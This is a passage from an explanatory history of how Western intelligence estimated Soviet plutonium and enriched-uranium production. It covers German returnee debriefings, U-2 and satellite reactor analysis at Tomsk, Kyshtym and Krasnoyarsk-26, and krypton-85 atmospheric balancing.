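The delay was partly deliberate. The Soviets knew most of the Germans would eventually go home and talk, so they took them off secret work well before letting them leave. Bukharin puts this cooling-off period at two years, the CIA at about two and a half, and Lowenhaupt at three. The CIA's figure fits the main group of scientists, who stopped classified work in autumn 1952 and began leaving in March 1955. Many of the prisoners had been doing ordinary factory work since 1951.

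During this time, the scientists at Agudzeri worked on projects such as purifying germanium for transistors and trained the Soviet staff who would replace them. For some, the gap was much longer than the official period. Most of Riehl's group had left Elektrostal six years before he returned, and Schuetze's visit to Verkh-Neyvinsk was also six years in the past.

The cooling-off period did little to protect information that stayed current. The plants did not move, and a chemist who had made a barrier in 1949 could still describe it in 1955. Cooling off was much more effective at hiding later decisions about which designs to build and on what scale. The use of separate Soviet teams hid even more, because a German often did not know whether anyone had used his work. The CIA could not establish whether Reinhold Reichmann's barrier, a rival to Thiessen's, had ever gone into full production. It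 took the awards that the Soviets gave Reichmann's widow and his Soviet successor in 1952 as a sign that the design had been valuable. This is reasonable but weak evidence, since an award does not show how many barriers a factory made.

No one who left in 1955 could have reported on the gas centrifuge pilot plant that opened at Verkh-Neyvinsk in 1957. The Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe had helped develop the technology. In 1967, Lowenhaupt still listed the centrifuge among the methods that the Soviets had not put into practice.

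Bukharin credits the Germans with much of the West's initial data on the program's facilities, people and technical directions. Their information also helped the West decide where to look next. According to *Britain's exploitation of Occupied Germany for scientific and technical intelligence*, American spy planes later flew over installations that German sources had located. Lowenhaupt writes that analysts could not have understood the U-2 photographs of the enrichment plants without the Germans' help.

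The best-known complaint about missing information dates from February 1954, before von Maydell and the scientists had returned, so it does not assess what they revealed. The CIA and the other agencies called enrichment capacity one of the most serious gaps in their knowledge. They could think of several courses the Soviets might have taken that fit the evidence, and they used an average value to calculate the weapons stockpile.

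The May 1965 estimate is a fairer test because by then the agencies had the debriefings and photographs of the plants, and Barwich had been in the West for eight months. The agencies were still very unsure how efficient the diffusion plants were.

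## Estimating plutonium from photographs of reactors

The Soviets had kept the Germans away from plutonium production, so the returnees could describe uranium metal and diffusion barriers but not the reactors. From 1957, American analysts had photographs of them. A plutonium reactor produces hundreds of megawatts of heat, which it releases through cooling towers or into a lake or river. An analyst who can measure the cooling can estimate the reactor's power, and from that how much plutonium it makes.

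### From heat to plutonium

The analyst counts the reactors and infers the thermal power of each one (its heat output, as opposed to any electricity it makes). The rest is multiplication:

plutonium (grams) = thermal power (MW) × days × share of time running × grams per megawatt-day.

The last number, von Hippel and colleagues' ratio of 0.86, is the most reliable. Its margin of 5 percent gives a range of about 0.82 to 0.90.

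In 1954, for example, the CIA and the other agencies estimated Soviet reactor power at 900 to 1,200 megawatts for 1952 and 1953. If the reactors ran 80 percent of the time and made 0.85 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, the lower figure gives 900 × 365 × 0.8 × 0.85, or about 223 kilograms a year, and the higher one gives 298 kilograms. The agencies expected 2,100 to 2,400 megawatts in 1957, which would mean 521 to 596 kilograms a year, and added that the Soviets might be able to expand faster.

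Raising the conversion factor from 0.82 to 0.90 increases the lowest of these results only from 215 to 237 kilograms. Cutting the running time from 80 to 50 percent lowers it to 140. The power figure could be off by even more, because the agencies settled on it more than three years before the first U-2 photographs of Soviet nuclear plants.

### The U-2 over Tomsk

Lowenhaupt had wanted such photographs since 1949. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, he recalls that after the first Soviet test he persuaded the Air Force member of the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee to propose flying a B-25 bomber from Iran over the Urals and ditching it beside an aircraft carrier in the Barents Sea. Secretary of State Dean Acheson refused permission. In July 1957 the CIA told Lowenhaupt to list atomic targets in central Asia and Siberia for the U-2 to photograph.

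The U-2 took its best pictures in a strip only five miles wide, and Tomsk was at the limit of its range, so the pilot could not search for the plant. Lowenhaupt had three reports from people who had lived in the area, two of them vague. The third came from a German prisoner who had worked as a tailor north of the city. He said that about 12,000 convicts had passed through a nearby camp within eight days in the spring of 1949 and gone to work in a fenced area. His Russian supervisor had told him that the fenced area was to be an atomic plant.

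Lowenhaupt also had the analysis of a fur hat. John Craig, a CIA scientific officer, had obtained the hat in 1956 from an ethnic German who had recently lived in Tomsk. Laboratories found 50 parts per billion of uranium on its surface, slightly enriched in uranium-235. They found no uranium-236, which forms in reactors and in nuclear explosions, so the uranium had come from neither. A test for plutonium was also negative. Lowenhaupt concluded that Tomsk had an enrichment plant and that the evidence was against there being a reactor with a reprocessing plant there.

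A U-2 photographed the site in clear weather on 21 August 1957. The tailor had given the right location, and there was an enrichment plant. The complex, which covered about 40 square miles, also had a reactor area and an unfinished plant for extracting plutonium. If nobody was reprocessing fuel at Tomsk yet, there would have been little plutonium to settle on clothes, which may be why no plutonium was found on the hat.

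The mission report, the first reading of the photographs, counted two reactors, one of them nearly finished. There were actually three, one already running and two under construction. The photo interpreter Richard Kroeck spent five months on Tomsk, although Lowenhaupt had expected good photographs to yield their information quickly. The Soviets had designed their plants from scratch, and the buildings did not look like American ones. He also could not tell from the photographs how long each plant had been running. In the spring of 1958, a defector who had served in a construction brigade at the site supplied many of the missing dates.

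### The Geneva film

That September, halfway through an international conference on atomic energy in Geneva, the Soviet delegation announced that an atomic power station had started up "somewhere in Siberia" and showed a film about it. Lowenhaupt's *Somewhere in Siberia* describes what the CIA learned from the film. Only one of the station's six planned units was complete. The Soviets said each unit would generate 100 megawatts of electricity at 22 percent efficiency, from a graphite reactor containing 200 tons of natural uranium. When an American scientist asked where the station was, the Soviets ignored the question, citing translation difficulties.

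Lowenhaupt had memorized the U-2 photographs of Tomsk because they were too secret to take to Geneva. Within seconds of seeing the reactor area on the screen, he picked out the spot where the cameraman must have stood.

The Soviets did not plan to hand over the film. Charles Reichardt, the director of intelligence at the US Atomic Energy Commission, therefore enlisted a group of American reactor engineers, who divided the plant's functions among themselves so that each could watch for particular details. They also photographed the screen with two Leica cameras, which Lowenhaupt had insisted was impossible. The Soviets eventually released parts of the film, but without most of the soundtrack and many of the more interesting shots. Several of the photographs taken in the cinema proved crucial.

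The analysts began by checking the claimed efficiency against the cooling towers. They knew from Russian technical literature that similar towers at a coal-fired station in Tomsk each got rid of 200 to 220 megawatts of heat. At 22 percent efficiency, a reactor would need to produce 455 megawatts of heat to generate 100 megawatts of electricity, leaving 355 megawatts of waste heat, which two towers could handle. But three towers were in use, which meant at least 600 megawatts of waste heat and an efficiency of no more than about 15 percent.

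People who saw the film had reported between two and five towers, so Lowenhaupt went to the last showing and counted four. He thought the fourth was a spare that the builders had installed early. If all four were in use, the efficiency would have been only about 11 percent.

The turbines allowed a more precise test. Charles Reeves, who had collected Russian publications on power stations for years, knew that Soviet builders spaced the beams in turbine halls 6 meters apart. This gave the CIA's photo interpreters a scale for measuring the turbines in the film. Reeves then found a matching drawing in a journal from November 1957. It showed the low-pressure end of a turbine made in Kharkov, which took 298 tons of steam an hour at about 108°C and generated 32 megawatts. Steam at that temperature gives up roughly 2.5 megajoules per kilogram in the turbine and condenser, so each turbine needed about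 210 megawatts of heat and turned about 15 percent of it into electricity. The film showed no high-pressure turbines that could have raised the efficiency, and the analysts settled on 14 percent for the whole station.

The reactor's efficiency made a large difference to the plutonium estimate. A 455-megawatt reactor running 80 percent of the time would make about 113 kilograms a year. At 14 percent efficiency, generating the same electricity would take a reactor of about 700 megawatts, which would make 174 kilograms. An analyst who believed the Soviet figure would have missed more than a third of the plutonium.

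### Measuring the core

Frank McKeon of the CIA tried to work out the size of the reactor. During the war he had bought equipment for the reactors at Hanford, the American plutonium plant. He counted 2,100 fuel rods, 20 control rods and 20 safety rods on the panels in the Soviet control room, which had a marker for every channel in the reactor.

He needed an object of known size to turn the pictures into measurements, and after many hours he had found none. Then he noticed a fuel rod hanging against a wall. Other photographs showed the same rod beside an air vent, and the vent beside the top of the reactor. If he could identify the wall, he could use the U-2's measurements of the building to work out the scale of all these pictures.

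The shadows on the wall sloped downward, which suggested late afternoon sun through a west window. McKeon took this to be the north wall, reasoning that at 57 degrees north the sun never shines toward the south. That is not quite right, because in June the sun there sets in the northwest. His second clue was that the wall lacked a window where the pattern called for one, and the aerial photograph showed a tower blocking that part of the north wall.

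The photo interpreters took the length of the building from the aerial photograph, subtracted the walls and eaves, and calculated that its beams stood about 5 meters apart. Using this spacing, they measured the top of the reactor as 37 feet across. They added 20 feet of floor on each side and 12 feet for walls and eaves to get a building width of 89 feet, exactly the width in the aerial photograph. However, they had assumed the width of the floor on the south side, so the match is slightly weaker evidence than it seems.

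The number of fuel rods is a better check. The top of the reactor was 26 square blocks across, and a circle of that width holds about 530 blocks. With four rods under each block, that makes about 2,120 rods, almost exactly McKeon's count. In this layout the rods would be about 8.5 inches apart, close to the 8 inches that the analysts expected in a graphite reactor using natural uranium. Confirming the reactor type was useful because in 1949 American analysts had been looking for heavy water reactors.

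One of the cinema photographs showed a gauge for the movement of a control rod, with a scale that ended at 7.5 meters, or 24.5 feet. A control rod travels the full height of the core, so the core had to be that tall. McKeon then divided the 200 tons of uranium among 2,100 rods of known length and calculated that each was about 1.2 inches thick, much like the fuel at Hanford.

### 700 or 1,700 megawatts

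Operators can run the same reactor at higher power if they can cool it better, so the size of a core does not determine its power. Hanford's C reactor had about as many channels as the later Soviet reactors. According to a 1992 reconstruction of the Soviet program on the Federation of American Scientists website, the C reactor was designed for 650 megawatts but was running at 2,310 within about eleven years.

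For Tomsk, the analysts combined the turbine data with the Soviets' published maximum fuel temperature, 220°C, and concluded that about 42,000 gallons of water flowed through the reactor. Lowenhaupt gives no unit of time, but only a flow per minute fits his other figures. At that rate, the water gives up about 11 megawatts for every degree Celsius it cools, so supplying 700 megawatts to the steam generators would cool it by about 63 degrees.

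The estimate of the reactor's power depended on what happened to the water next. If the operators pumped it back into the reactor, it had to regain only those 63 degrees, and the reactor ran at 700 megawatts. But the 1957 photographs showed a discharge line leading from the main pumphouse, so the operators could also discard the hot water and pump in cold water. The cold water would have to warm up by about 150 degrees, which would put the reactor's power at 1,700 megawatts.

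| | Water recirculates | Water goes to waste |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Heat leaving through the cooling towers | 600 MW | 600 MW |
| Heat leaving in the discharged water | 0 | 1,000 MW |
| Total reactor power | 700 MW | 1,700 MW |
| Plutonium a year, running 80 percent of the time | 174 kg | 422 kg |

The towers and turbines would look the same in both cases, so they set only a minimum for the reactor's power. At the higher power, this one reactor would have made more plutonium in a year than the agencies' 1954 figures imply for all the Soviet reactors in 1953.

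Lowenhaupt writes that the analysts had deduced the reactor's characteristics "with very great precision indeed". That is fair for the dimensions, but the two possible plutonium figures differ by a factor of 2.4. He thought the design showed that plutonium was the main purpose and electricity a by-product, which makes the higher power more plausible. The discharge line shows that the operators could run the reactor that way, but not how often they did. The older reactor at Tomsk generated no electricity, so the analysts could not use turbines to estimate even a minimum for its power.

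### The lake at Kyshtym

Kyshtym had no cooling towers to count, because Kurchatov had wanted a lakeside site to avoid the steam they give off. The main objection was that the lake would help enemy pilots find the plant. Bukharin quotes Kurchatov's reply that this part of the Urals was full of lakes of a similar shape.

The lake also made the reactors' power harder to estimate. To calculate the heat going into it, an analyst needed to know how much water the reactors used and how much it warmed up, and an ordinary aerial photograph shows neither. The operators could also raise the power without building anything as conspicuous as a cooling tower. The first production reactor at Kyshtym went from 100 to 500 megawatts, according to the Federation of American Scientists reconstruction. This gap was important because Kyshtym was the Soviets' major plutonium complex, according to the CIA's *Decryption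 of a Picture*.

The Americans also had trouble photographing the plutonium complex. Powers flew over it on 1 May 1960, but the Soviets shot down his plane, so its pictures never reached the analysts. (The history website Weapons and Warfare gives the correct date; Bukharin puts the flight in 1961.) The CIA's *Probable High-Explosive Test Area*, a photographic report from the same year as the flight, describes bunkers and other structures near Kyshtym. Clouds prevented the interpreters from working out how the site was connected to the plutonium complex.

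### From aircraft to satellites

The United States stopped flying U-2s over the Soviet Union after Francis Gary Powers was shot down in May 1960. That August it recovered the first film from CORONA, a series of satellites that dropped their film to earth in capsules. The early pictures were much coarser than the U-2's, but the satellites could cover far more ground and photograph the same place repeatedly. From 1963 a second series, GAMBIT, took much sharper pictures of selected sites.

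Photographs taken on different dates helped analysts estimate how long a reactor had operated, which a single U-2 flight could not show. By comparing them, analysts could work out roughly when a building went up and when workers finished the outside. They still had to guess when the reactor had started and how much of the time it ran.

Bukharin says that the United States had identified every Soviet fissile material production center by 1965. Overhead photography was largely responsible for this success. He adds that Soviet secrecy remained very effective at hiding what happened inside buildings that Americans could easily see from space. *Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), a summary of an American document from September 1969, mentions large reactor complexes but says that their capacity could rise or fall with military needs and with how much material the Soviets could get from other reactors,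 such as those for power and propulsion.

### Krasnoyarsk-26, inside the mountain

The Soviets built the reactors of Krasnoyarsk-26 underground, in a mountain beside the Yenisei River. From outside, the work looked like mining. In early 1951 a defector the Americans called Icarus reported that many trainloads of mining equipment had gone there the year before from Wismut, the uranium company in East Germany. He assumed the Soviets were opening a uranium mine. Lowenhaupt writes that by 1952 all the administrative centers in the area had disappeared from the official Soviet directory. A German prisoner who had worked on the site for several years later passed on hearsay about many kilometers of concrete-lined tunnels, which would be unusual for a mine.

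The first aerial photographs came from Genetrix, a program that sent camera balloons drifting across the Soviet Union. A balloon recovered in early 1957 in the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, had photographed a new city with laboratories and workshops, and what Lowenhaupt calls "a vast mining enterprise". The tunnels were for reactors, but digging them required much the same equipment as mining and left similar heaps of rock, so the most visible evidence fitted either explanation. The CIA hoped that a U-2 flight that August would settle the question, but heavy cloud covered the site.

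A source who had been there in mid-1957 gave the CIA a much closer view. Burr, who published the agency's report, thinks the source may have been a returned German prisoner. The source said the plant was entirely underground, eight watchtowers guarded it, and great heat rose from the elevator shaft all day. The workers sweated so much that they went to a free buffet for milk. Some people there were convinced it was an atomic plant, although a regulation forbade the guards to speculate.

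The heat is doubtful evidence of a reactor, because the reactor may not have been running when the source was there. Burr says that plutonium production started in 1958, while the Federation of American Scientists reconstruction has the first reactor starting in 1957. Even if the reactor was running, the CIA could not have learned from his account how powerful it was.

The US estimate from about 1961 still did not count Krasnoyarsk-26 as a plutonium producer, although, going by Burr's date, it had been making plutonium for about three years. *The Soviet Nuclear Program* records that the agencies had identified two major production sites, Kyshtym and Tomsk, and thought there might be others but lacked the evidence to confirm them. The agencies also disagreed about total output because the available evidence supported different estimates.

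According to Bukharin, the CIA's photo analysts had correctly identified the Dodonovo site by 1965. That January, they enlarged a photograph of what they called its northern operational area for the agency's nuclear energy specialists, according to the CIA's *Photographic Enlargements of the Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex, USSR* (1965).

The CIA's *Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex* (1970) gives an idea of what satellite pictures could show by then. The interpreters traced the rail lines and found a railroad tunnel entrance, steam pipes running into smaller utility tunnels, and two 35-kilovolt power lines to the underground area. They also saw the remains of the labor camp and dated a steam plant to 1962–63. But they could not determine the purpose of a large walled factory in the town, even after repeatedly observing the railroad cars that served it.

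These observations gave clues to the age and size of the underground plant but did not show how powerful its reactors were. The steam pipes carried heat into the mountain. The power lines supplied equipment such as pumps and fans, and analysts cannot infer a plutonium reactor's output from the electricity supplied to it.

According to the Federation of American Scientists reconstruction, the reactors discharged hot cooling water into the Yenisei, where investigators in 1990 traced radioactive contamination for more than 800 kilometers downstream. The warm water was the outside sign most closely tied to the reactors' power. But about 3,000 cubic meters of water flow past Krasnoyarsk each second, and a 2,000-megawatt reactor would warm the river by less than 0.2°C once the water had mixed. To estimate the power, analysts would have needed to measure the flow and temperature close to the outlet.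 The 1990 survey documents the discharge, but it is not evidence that American analysts used the warm water to estimate reactor power during the Cold War.

### Reconstructions from the 1990s

Even at the end of the Cold War, outsiders were unsure what kind of reactors the mountain contained. In 1991, analysts whose article is on the Federation of American Scientists website still believed that all three used heavy water. The 1992 reconstruction treats them as graphite reactors, assumes that each ran at about 2,000 megawatts, like the later reactors at Kyshtym, and estimates that together they made about 30 tons of plutonium equivalent.

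That figure depends heavily on the assumption that the reactors produced half of what they could have made at full power all year round. The reconstruction had no operating records to support this. It used 50 percent because that made the total for all the Soviet sites agree with what Russian officials had said, and it notes that the choice could just as easily have been 60 percent, which would raise the total by a fifth. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production*, a 1993 compilation, assumes 80 percent for the reactors then still running at Tomsk and Krasnoyarsk-26. If Krasnoyarsk-26 had run at that rate throughout, the estimate for it would rise from 30 tons to 48.

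The reconstruction is also less reliable on some points than the older intelligence. It has the Tomsk reactors starting up about a year apart, beginning in 1958, although the CIA had learned that one was already running in August 1957. Because the reconstruction adjusts the operating rate to fit the Russian statements, its agreement with them does not confirm either. An independent check required evidence that did not depend on the reactors' power or running time, such as the krypton-85 that reprocessing released into the air.

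## Estimating plutonium from krypton-85 in the air

A small share of the atoms that split in a reactor leave krypton-85 behind. The gas stays in the fuel until reprocessing, then escapes through the plant's chimney. Krypton hardly reacts with anything, so it is difficult to trap and accumulates in the air. With a half-life of 10.76 years, krypton-85 can spread through both hemispheres before most of it decays.

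Almost no krypton-85 occurs naturally. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *85Kr (krypton-85)* puts the natural amount in the world at about 14 curies, where one curie is 37 billion radioactive decays a second. Extracting the 6.4 kilograms of plutonium in the first Soviet bomb would have released about 2,800 curies, 200 times as much.

American engineers recognized by 1950 that krypton-85 could reveal a plutonium program. Hanford Site's *Feasibility survey* (1950), which examined removing krypton there, noted that krypton-85 forms in direct proportion to plutonium and could be detected in air samples taken a considerable distance away. The interest in removing the gas presumably came from a worry that Soviet analysts could use it to estimate American plutonium production.

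### From fissions to curies per gram

Von Hippel and colleagues start from the share of fissions that produce krypton-85, which is 0.285 percent for uranium-235. That works out at 0.405 curies for every gram of uranium-235 that splits. Some of the new plutonium also splits before the fuel leaves the reactor, and it yields less than half as much krypton, 0.177 curies per gram. In a reactor making weapon-grade plutonium, each megawatt-day of heat comes from splitting about 0.936 grams of uranium-235 and 0.103 grams of plutonium-239:

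0.936 × 0.405 + 0.103 × 0.177 = 0.397 curies per megawatt-day.

If a year passes between fission and reprocessing, about 6 percent of the krypton decays, which leaves 0.373 curies. The same megawatt-day makes 0.86 grams of plutonium, so the plant releases

0.373 ÷ 0.86 = 0.43 curies per gram of plutonium,

or 430,000 curies per tonne. The reactor's power cancels out. Schoeppner, Glaser and Walker (2015), in *Detecting clandestine plutonium separation activities with krypton-85*, use a minimum of 16 trillion decays a second per kilogram of plutonium, which is the same ratio in other units.

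### Balancing the world's krypton

An air sample contains krypton from every reprocessing plant in the world, so the analyst has to draw up an account for the whole atmosphere:

Soviet release = rise in the atmosphere's krypton-85 + decay over the same period − releases from everywhere else.

The first term requires a world average. According to von Hippel and colleagues, surface air in the Northern Hemisphere contained about 20.1 picocuries (trillionths of a curie) of krypton-85 per cubic meter at the start of 1984. The Southern Hemisphere and the stratosphere contained less, so the world average was about 17.9. The whole atmosphere would fill about 4 billion billion cubic meters at ground-level pressure, so it held roughly 72 million curies.

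For the three years from 1981 to 1983, their figures give this balance:

| | Million curies |
|---|---|
| Rise in the amount in the atmosphere | 5.6 |
| Decay during the three years | 13.4 |
| Total released worldwide | 19.0 |
| Released outside the Communist countries | 11.0 |
| Remainder | 8.0 |

The remainder therefore averaged about 2.7 million curies a year, which corresponds to 6.2 tonnes of plutonium a year. Without the correction for decay, the estimate of Soviet releases would have been negative, because the amount in the air rose by only 5.6 million curies, about half of what plants outside the Communist countries had released.

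Subtraction also magnifies errors. If the non-Communist releases were 10 percent larger than estimated, the remainder would fall from 8.0 to 6.9 million curies, a drop of 14 percent.

### The first samples

*The radioactivity of atmospheric krypton in 1949–1950* (Turkevich, Winsberg and colleagues, 1997) described some of the earliest evidence. A liter of krypton taken from the air gave fewer than 5 decays a minute in the mid-1940s and about 100 by the late 1940s. The samples came from commercial air-liquefaction plants in the northeastern United States. A special consultant to US government agencies procured them, so officials were probably interested in the results.

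Krypton makes up about one part per million of air, so if krypton-85 were spread evenly through the atmosphere, 100 decays a minute per liter of krypton would mean a total of about 200,000 curies. That amount is produced along with nearly half a tonne of plutonium. American production could explain all of it. Hanford had three reactors during the war. If each ran at 250 megawatts for 80 percent of the time, as von Hippel and colleagues assume for the early years, their fuel would have released 82,000 curies a year, enough to reach the total in two and a half years.

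Krypton-85 from the first Soviet production reactor would have been almost undetectable. At its original 100 megawatts, and with the same running time, the reactor would have added about 11,000 curies a year, or 5 percent of what was already in the air. To detect this, an analyst would have needed to know both the world average and the American releases to within a few percent.

The US government continued to sample the air. AFOAT-1, a secret Air Force unit, had helped detect the Soviet test of 1949. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the unit was also interested in the production of plutonium and enriched uranium. Lehman (2016), in *Nuclear fallout and US weapons policy 1940 1964*, writes that its detection system produced "remarkably accurate" data on Soviet plutonium inventories and tests. *Nuisance to nemesis*, a study of the same system,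 describes the unit's data on the Soviet threat as an extraordinary influence on the early National Intelligence Estimates.

AFOAT-1 had advantages over anyone outside the government. The US government knew how much fuel it had reprocessed, and American aircraft were already collecting air samples on flights from Alaska. But "remarkably accurate" is hard to reconcile with the estimates, because the agencies still disagreed about Soviet plutonium output in about 1961, and a reliable krypton balance should have narrowed that disagreement considerably.

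### The calculation of 1985–86

Von Hippel, Albright and Levi made their own estimate from published measurements of krypton-85. The most accurate series came from Europe, but within a few hundred kilometers of the British and French reprocessing plants, where a passing plume could more than double the concentration. They therefore used air samples from ships crossing the Atlantic from north to south, on one voyage in 1964, another in 1972 and six in the early 1980s. For the stratosphere they had measurements only from 1973, and they assumed that the ratio of the krypton-85 concentration there to that in surface air had not changed.

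The choice of ocean air mattered because the background at Freiburg, in West Germany, was about 9 percent higher than the average over the northern oceans, even with the plumes removed. Using the Freiburg level for the whole hemisphere, and scaling everything else to it, would have overstated total world releases by 9 percent and the Soviet remainder by nearly a quarter. Later Russian figures also suggest that western European air was unrepresentative of the hemisphere. Korsakov and Tertyshnik (2013), in *Krypton-85 in the atmosphere*, used commercial krypton, as Turkevich had, to measure the air over European Russia between 1971 and 1995. Their results were 15 percent below those from western Europe.

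The second half of the work was to reconstruct what everyone else had released. For the United States, von Hippel and colleagues calculated most of it from the heat output of the production reactors. Their prediction for the Savannah River plant in South Carolina agreed well with the average release reported there between 1971 and 1983. They calculated British releases from the output of the country's reactors, again with good agreement. French records were contradictory. The plant at La Hague had reported about 50 percent more krypton than its fuel should have contained, and the French government did not answer repeated requests for an explanation. This left less than a million curies in doubt. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere had added 3 to 4.3 million curies, according to two United Nations estimates.

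By the end of 1983, the world had released 144.8 million curies of krypton-85. Weapon tests and the non-Communist countries accounted for about 86 million, leaving 59.2 million, plus or minus 10.2 million. That margin is about 17 percent of the remainder, although von Hippel and colleagues thought they knew total world releases to within about 3 percent and the non-Communist share to within 10 percent. They rounded the remainder to 60 million curies and calculated an upper bound of 140 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, plus or minus 25. This figure covers production only to the end of 1983, so it does not necessarily conflict with Bukharin's later estimate of 177 tons for weapons.

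The same subtraction at earlier dates, with each remainder converted at 0.43 curies per gram, gives:

| Date | Remainder (million curies) | Plutonium (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1955 | −0.6 ± 1.0 | −1 ± 2 |
| Mid-1958 | 0.0 ± 3.3 | 0 ± 8 |
| End of 1964 | 12.3 ± 5.8 | 29 ± 13 |
| Mid-1972 | 22.7 ± 9.0 | 53 ± 21 |
| End of 1980 | 51.2 ± 8.4 | 119 ± 20 |
| End of 1983 | 59.2 ± 10.2 | 138 ± 24 |

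For the 1950s, the method detects no Soviet plutonium. The agencies' 1954 forecast implied production of little more than half a tonne a year by 1957, while the uncertainty in the krypton balance for mid-1958 was 8 tonnes. If AFOAT-1 measured Soviet plutonium accurately in that decade, its data must have been far better than any published in scientific journals.

The results became useful only after Soviet output had grown. From mid-1972 to the end of 1983, the remainder corresponds to 7.4 ± 2.8 tonnes of plutonium a year, comparable to American production at its peak in the early 1960s. The United States had since shut down most of its production reactors, but von Hippel and colleagues thought it most plausible that the Soviet Union had not cut back. Even the bottom of the range, 4.6 tonnes a year, implies a large program.

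### Errors in both directions

Most of the likely errors make the plutonium total too high, which is why von Hippel and colleagues treated it as an upper bound. Krypton escapes whenever a plant dissolves used fuel, whether or not the fuel contains plutonium for bombs. Submarine reactors, for example, run on enriched uranium, and operators reprocess their used fuel to recover the remaining uranium. For each tonne of uranium-235 that has split in such fuel, the krypton released would add about 0.9 tonnes to the estimate of weapon-grade plutonium.

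Reactors making tritium cause a similar error, because fission of uranium-235 produces the same amount of krypton whether the spare neutrons make plutonium or tritium. In this respect, krypton measures something close to the "plutonium equivalent" in the American estimates.

Von Hippel and colleagues gauged the size of these effects by applying the krypton method to the United States. It gave 110 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, whereas their estimate from reactor records was about 90. If the Soviet Union had reprocessed a similar mixture of fuel, the same correction would reduce the Soviet estimate from 140 tonnes to about 115. But von Hippel's group had little information about the Soviet mixture, and believed from "rather sparse indications" that it included very little fuel from civilian power stations. Any such fuel they had missed would have made the plutonium estimate too high.

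The remainder also includes releases from other Communist countries, so the method counts China's plutonium as Soviet. The calculation assumes that only 0.2 percent of the krypton in non-Communist power reactor fuel leaked out without reprocessing. If the true share was 1 percent, another 2.8 million curies came from outside the Soviet Union, and the Soviet total is 6 or 7 tonnes too high. Mistakes about Western reprocessing could make the Soviet figure too high or too low. An error of 10 percent in the non-Communist total would move the Soviet figure by about 20 tonnes.

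Other errors make the total too low. Krypton-85 decays while used fuel waits in storage, so fuel dissolved five years after fission releases 23 percent less than fuel dissolved after one year. The balance also omits plutonium in fuel that has not yet been reprocessed. This matters less for counting warheads, because plutonium must be separated from the fuel before it can be used in a bomb, but it means that krypton reveals reactor output only after a delay.

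The Soviet Union also had two breeder reactors, which make very pure plutonium in a blanket of uranium around the core. Few atoms split in the blanket, so reprocessing it would release little krypton. According to von Hippel and colleagues' figures, the two reactors had made only about a tonne of this plutonium by the end of 1983.

The method would have underestimated Soviet plutonium production if the plants had captured much of their krypton-85. The Soviets captured some, which they sold abroad for about $300 a curie in 1982. At that price, the krypton from producing one tonne of plutonium would have cost $130 million, so they are unlikely to have sold much of it. Von Hippel and colleagues assumed that the captured share was negligible, as it was in the United States, but they had no direct evidence from the Soviet plants. A government that wanted to hide its production would have had a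 reason to capture even krypton it could not sell.

Samples from a plant's chimney could have resolved some of the confusion about fuel. Nakhleh, Perry and colleagues calculated in *Noble Gas Atmospheric Monitoring at Reprocessing Facilities* that the stable isotopes of krypton and xenon in the exhaust should indicate the type of fuel and how much energy it had produced. Weapon-grade plutonium comes from fuel that has produced relatively little energy. But this method requires instruments at the plant, and the Americans had no access to Soviet plants during the Cold War.

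### Why small plants are now hard to find

Today analysts usually want to know whether a country has a secret reprocessing plant, and krypton-85 from known plants makes one harder to detect. Schoeppner and colleagues put the average concentration in the Northern Hemisphere in 2006 at 1.5 becquerels (decays per second) per cubic meter, about twice the level at the start of 1984. La Hague alone released about 6.1 million curies in 2010, almost as much as the whole world released in an average year between 1981 and 1983, and nearly 400 times Schoeppner and colleagues' estimate for Dimona, the Israeli plant.

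At these levels, a world balance like the one from 1986 would not reveal even a large program. The atmosphere now contains roughly 150 million curies of krypton-85, so a 1 percent measurement error corresponds to about 3.5 tonnes of plutonium. Researchers therefore look for plumes, the temporary peaks downwind of a plant. Schoeppner and colleagues simulated a year of releases from the ten plants active in 2010. They assumed that a plume could be recognized only if it raised the local concentration by at least 10 percent. On 40 percent of the world's land, fluctuations from known plants were already that large.

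They then added imaginary secret plants. One in central France made no visible difference because emissions from existing plants nearby masked it. One on the Great Plains of North America also stayed hidden because strong, steady winds diluted the gas. A plant in South America was easier to find, but it raised concentrations by at least 10 percent over only 175,000 square kilometers, about 0.1 percent of the world's land. The chance that at least one sample would come from that area was 11 percent with 100 samples from random places and 69 percent with 1,000.

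Schoeppner and Glaser concluded in *Present and future potential of krypton-85 for the detection of clandestine reprocessing* (2016) that a feasible search could find only plants separating at least 8 kilograms of plutonium a week. That is 416 kilograms a year, about as much as the Tomsk reactor in the Geneva film would have made at 1,700 megawatts, so a secret plant serving a reactor of that size would be barely detectable. A plant separating one bomb's worth of plutonium every few months would be well below the detection limit.

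Better instruments have not removed this limit, because even a precise measurement does not identify which plant released the gas. Kersting, Schlosser and colleagues (2020), in *Krypton-85 datasets of the northern and southern hemisphere*, compiled about 8,000 measurements from the past 60 years, mainly to help scientists date groundwater and ice. According to *Modelling 85Kr datasets with python for applications in tracer hydrology*, a station typically draws krypton from 10 cubic meters of air over a week, and a laboratory then counts its decays with an uncertainty of about 3 percent. Newer equipment can count the atoms themselves, which makes it practical to work with small samples. *High-precision 81Kr dating overcomes radiocarbon limits in Late Pleistocene groundwater* reports using this equipment to measure krypton-85 at less than 1 percent of the modern level.

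Schoeppner and colleagues suggest that known plants declare their releases daily, so that analysts could subtract those plumes from their measurements. The plants could also freeze the krypton out of their exhaust, at considerable cost, and the background would then gradually decay.

Krypton-85 measurements could not help to estimate production of highly enriched uranium (HEU), because enrichment separates atoms without splitting them and so produces no krypton. In 1986, von Hippel and colleagues could not estimate the Soviet HEU stockpile at all. Analysts had to measure the electricity that the enrichment plants consumed to make such an estimate.

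## Estimating enriched uranium from electricity use

In February 1954, the CIA and other American agencies had only "meager evidence" about Soviet uranium enrichment. Production of highly enriched uranium (HEU) seemed to lag behind plutonium production, but the agencies could not tell whether the Soviets had planned this or had run into technical trouble. But enrichment plants use a lot of electricity, and power stations and transmission lines are hard to hide.

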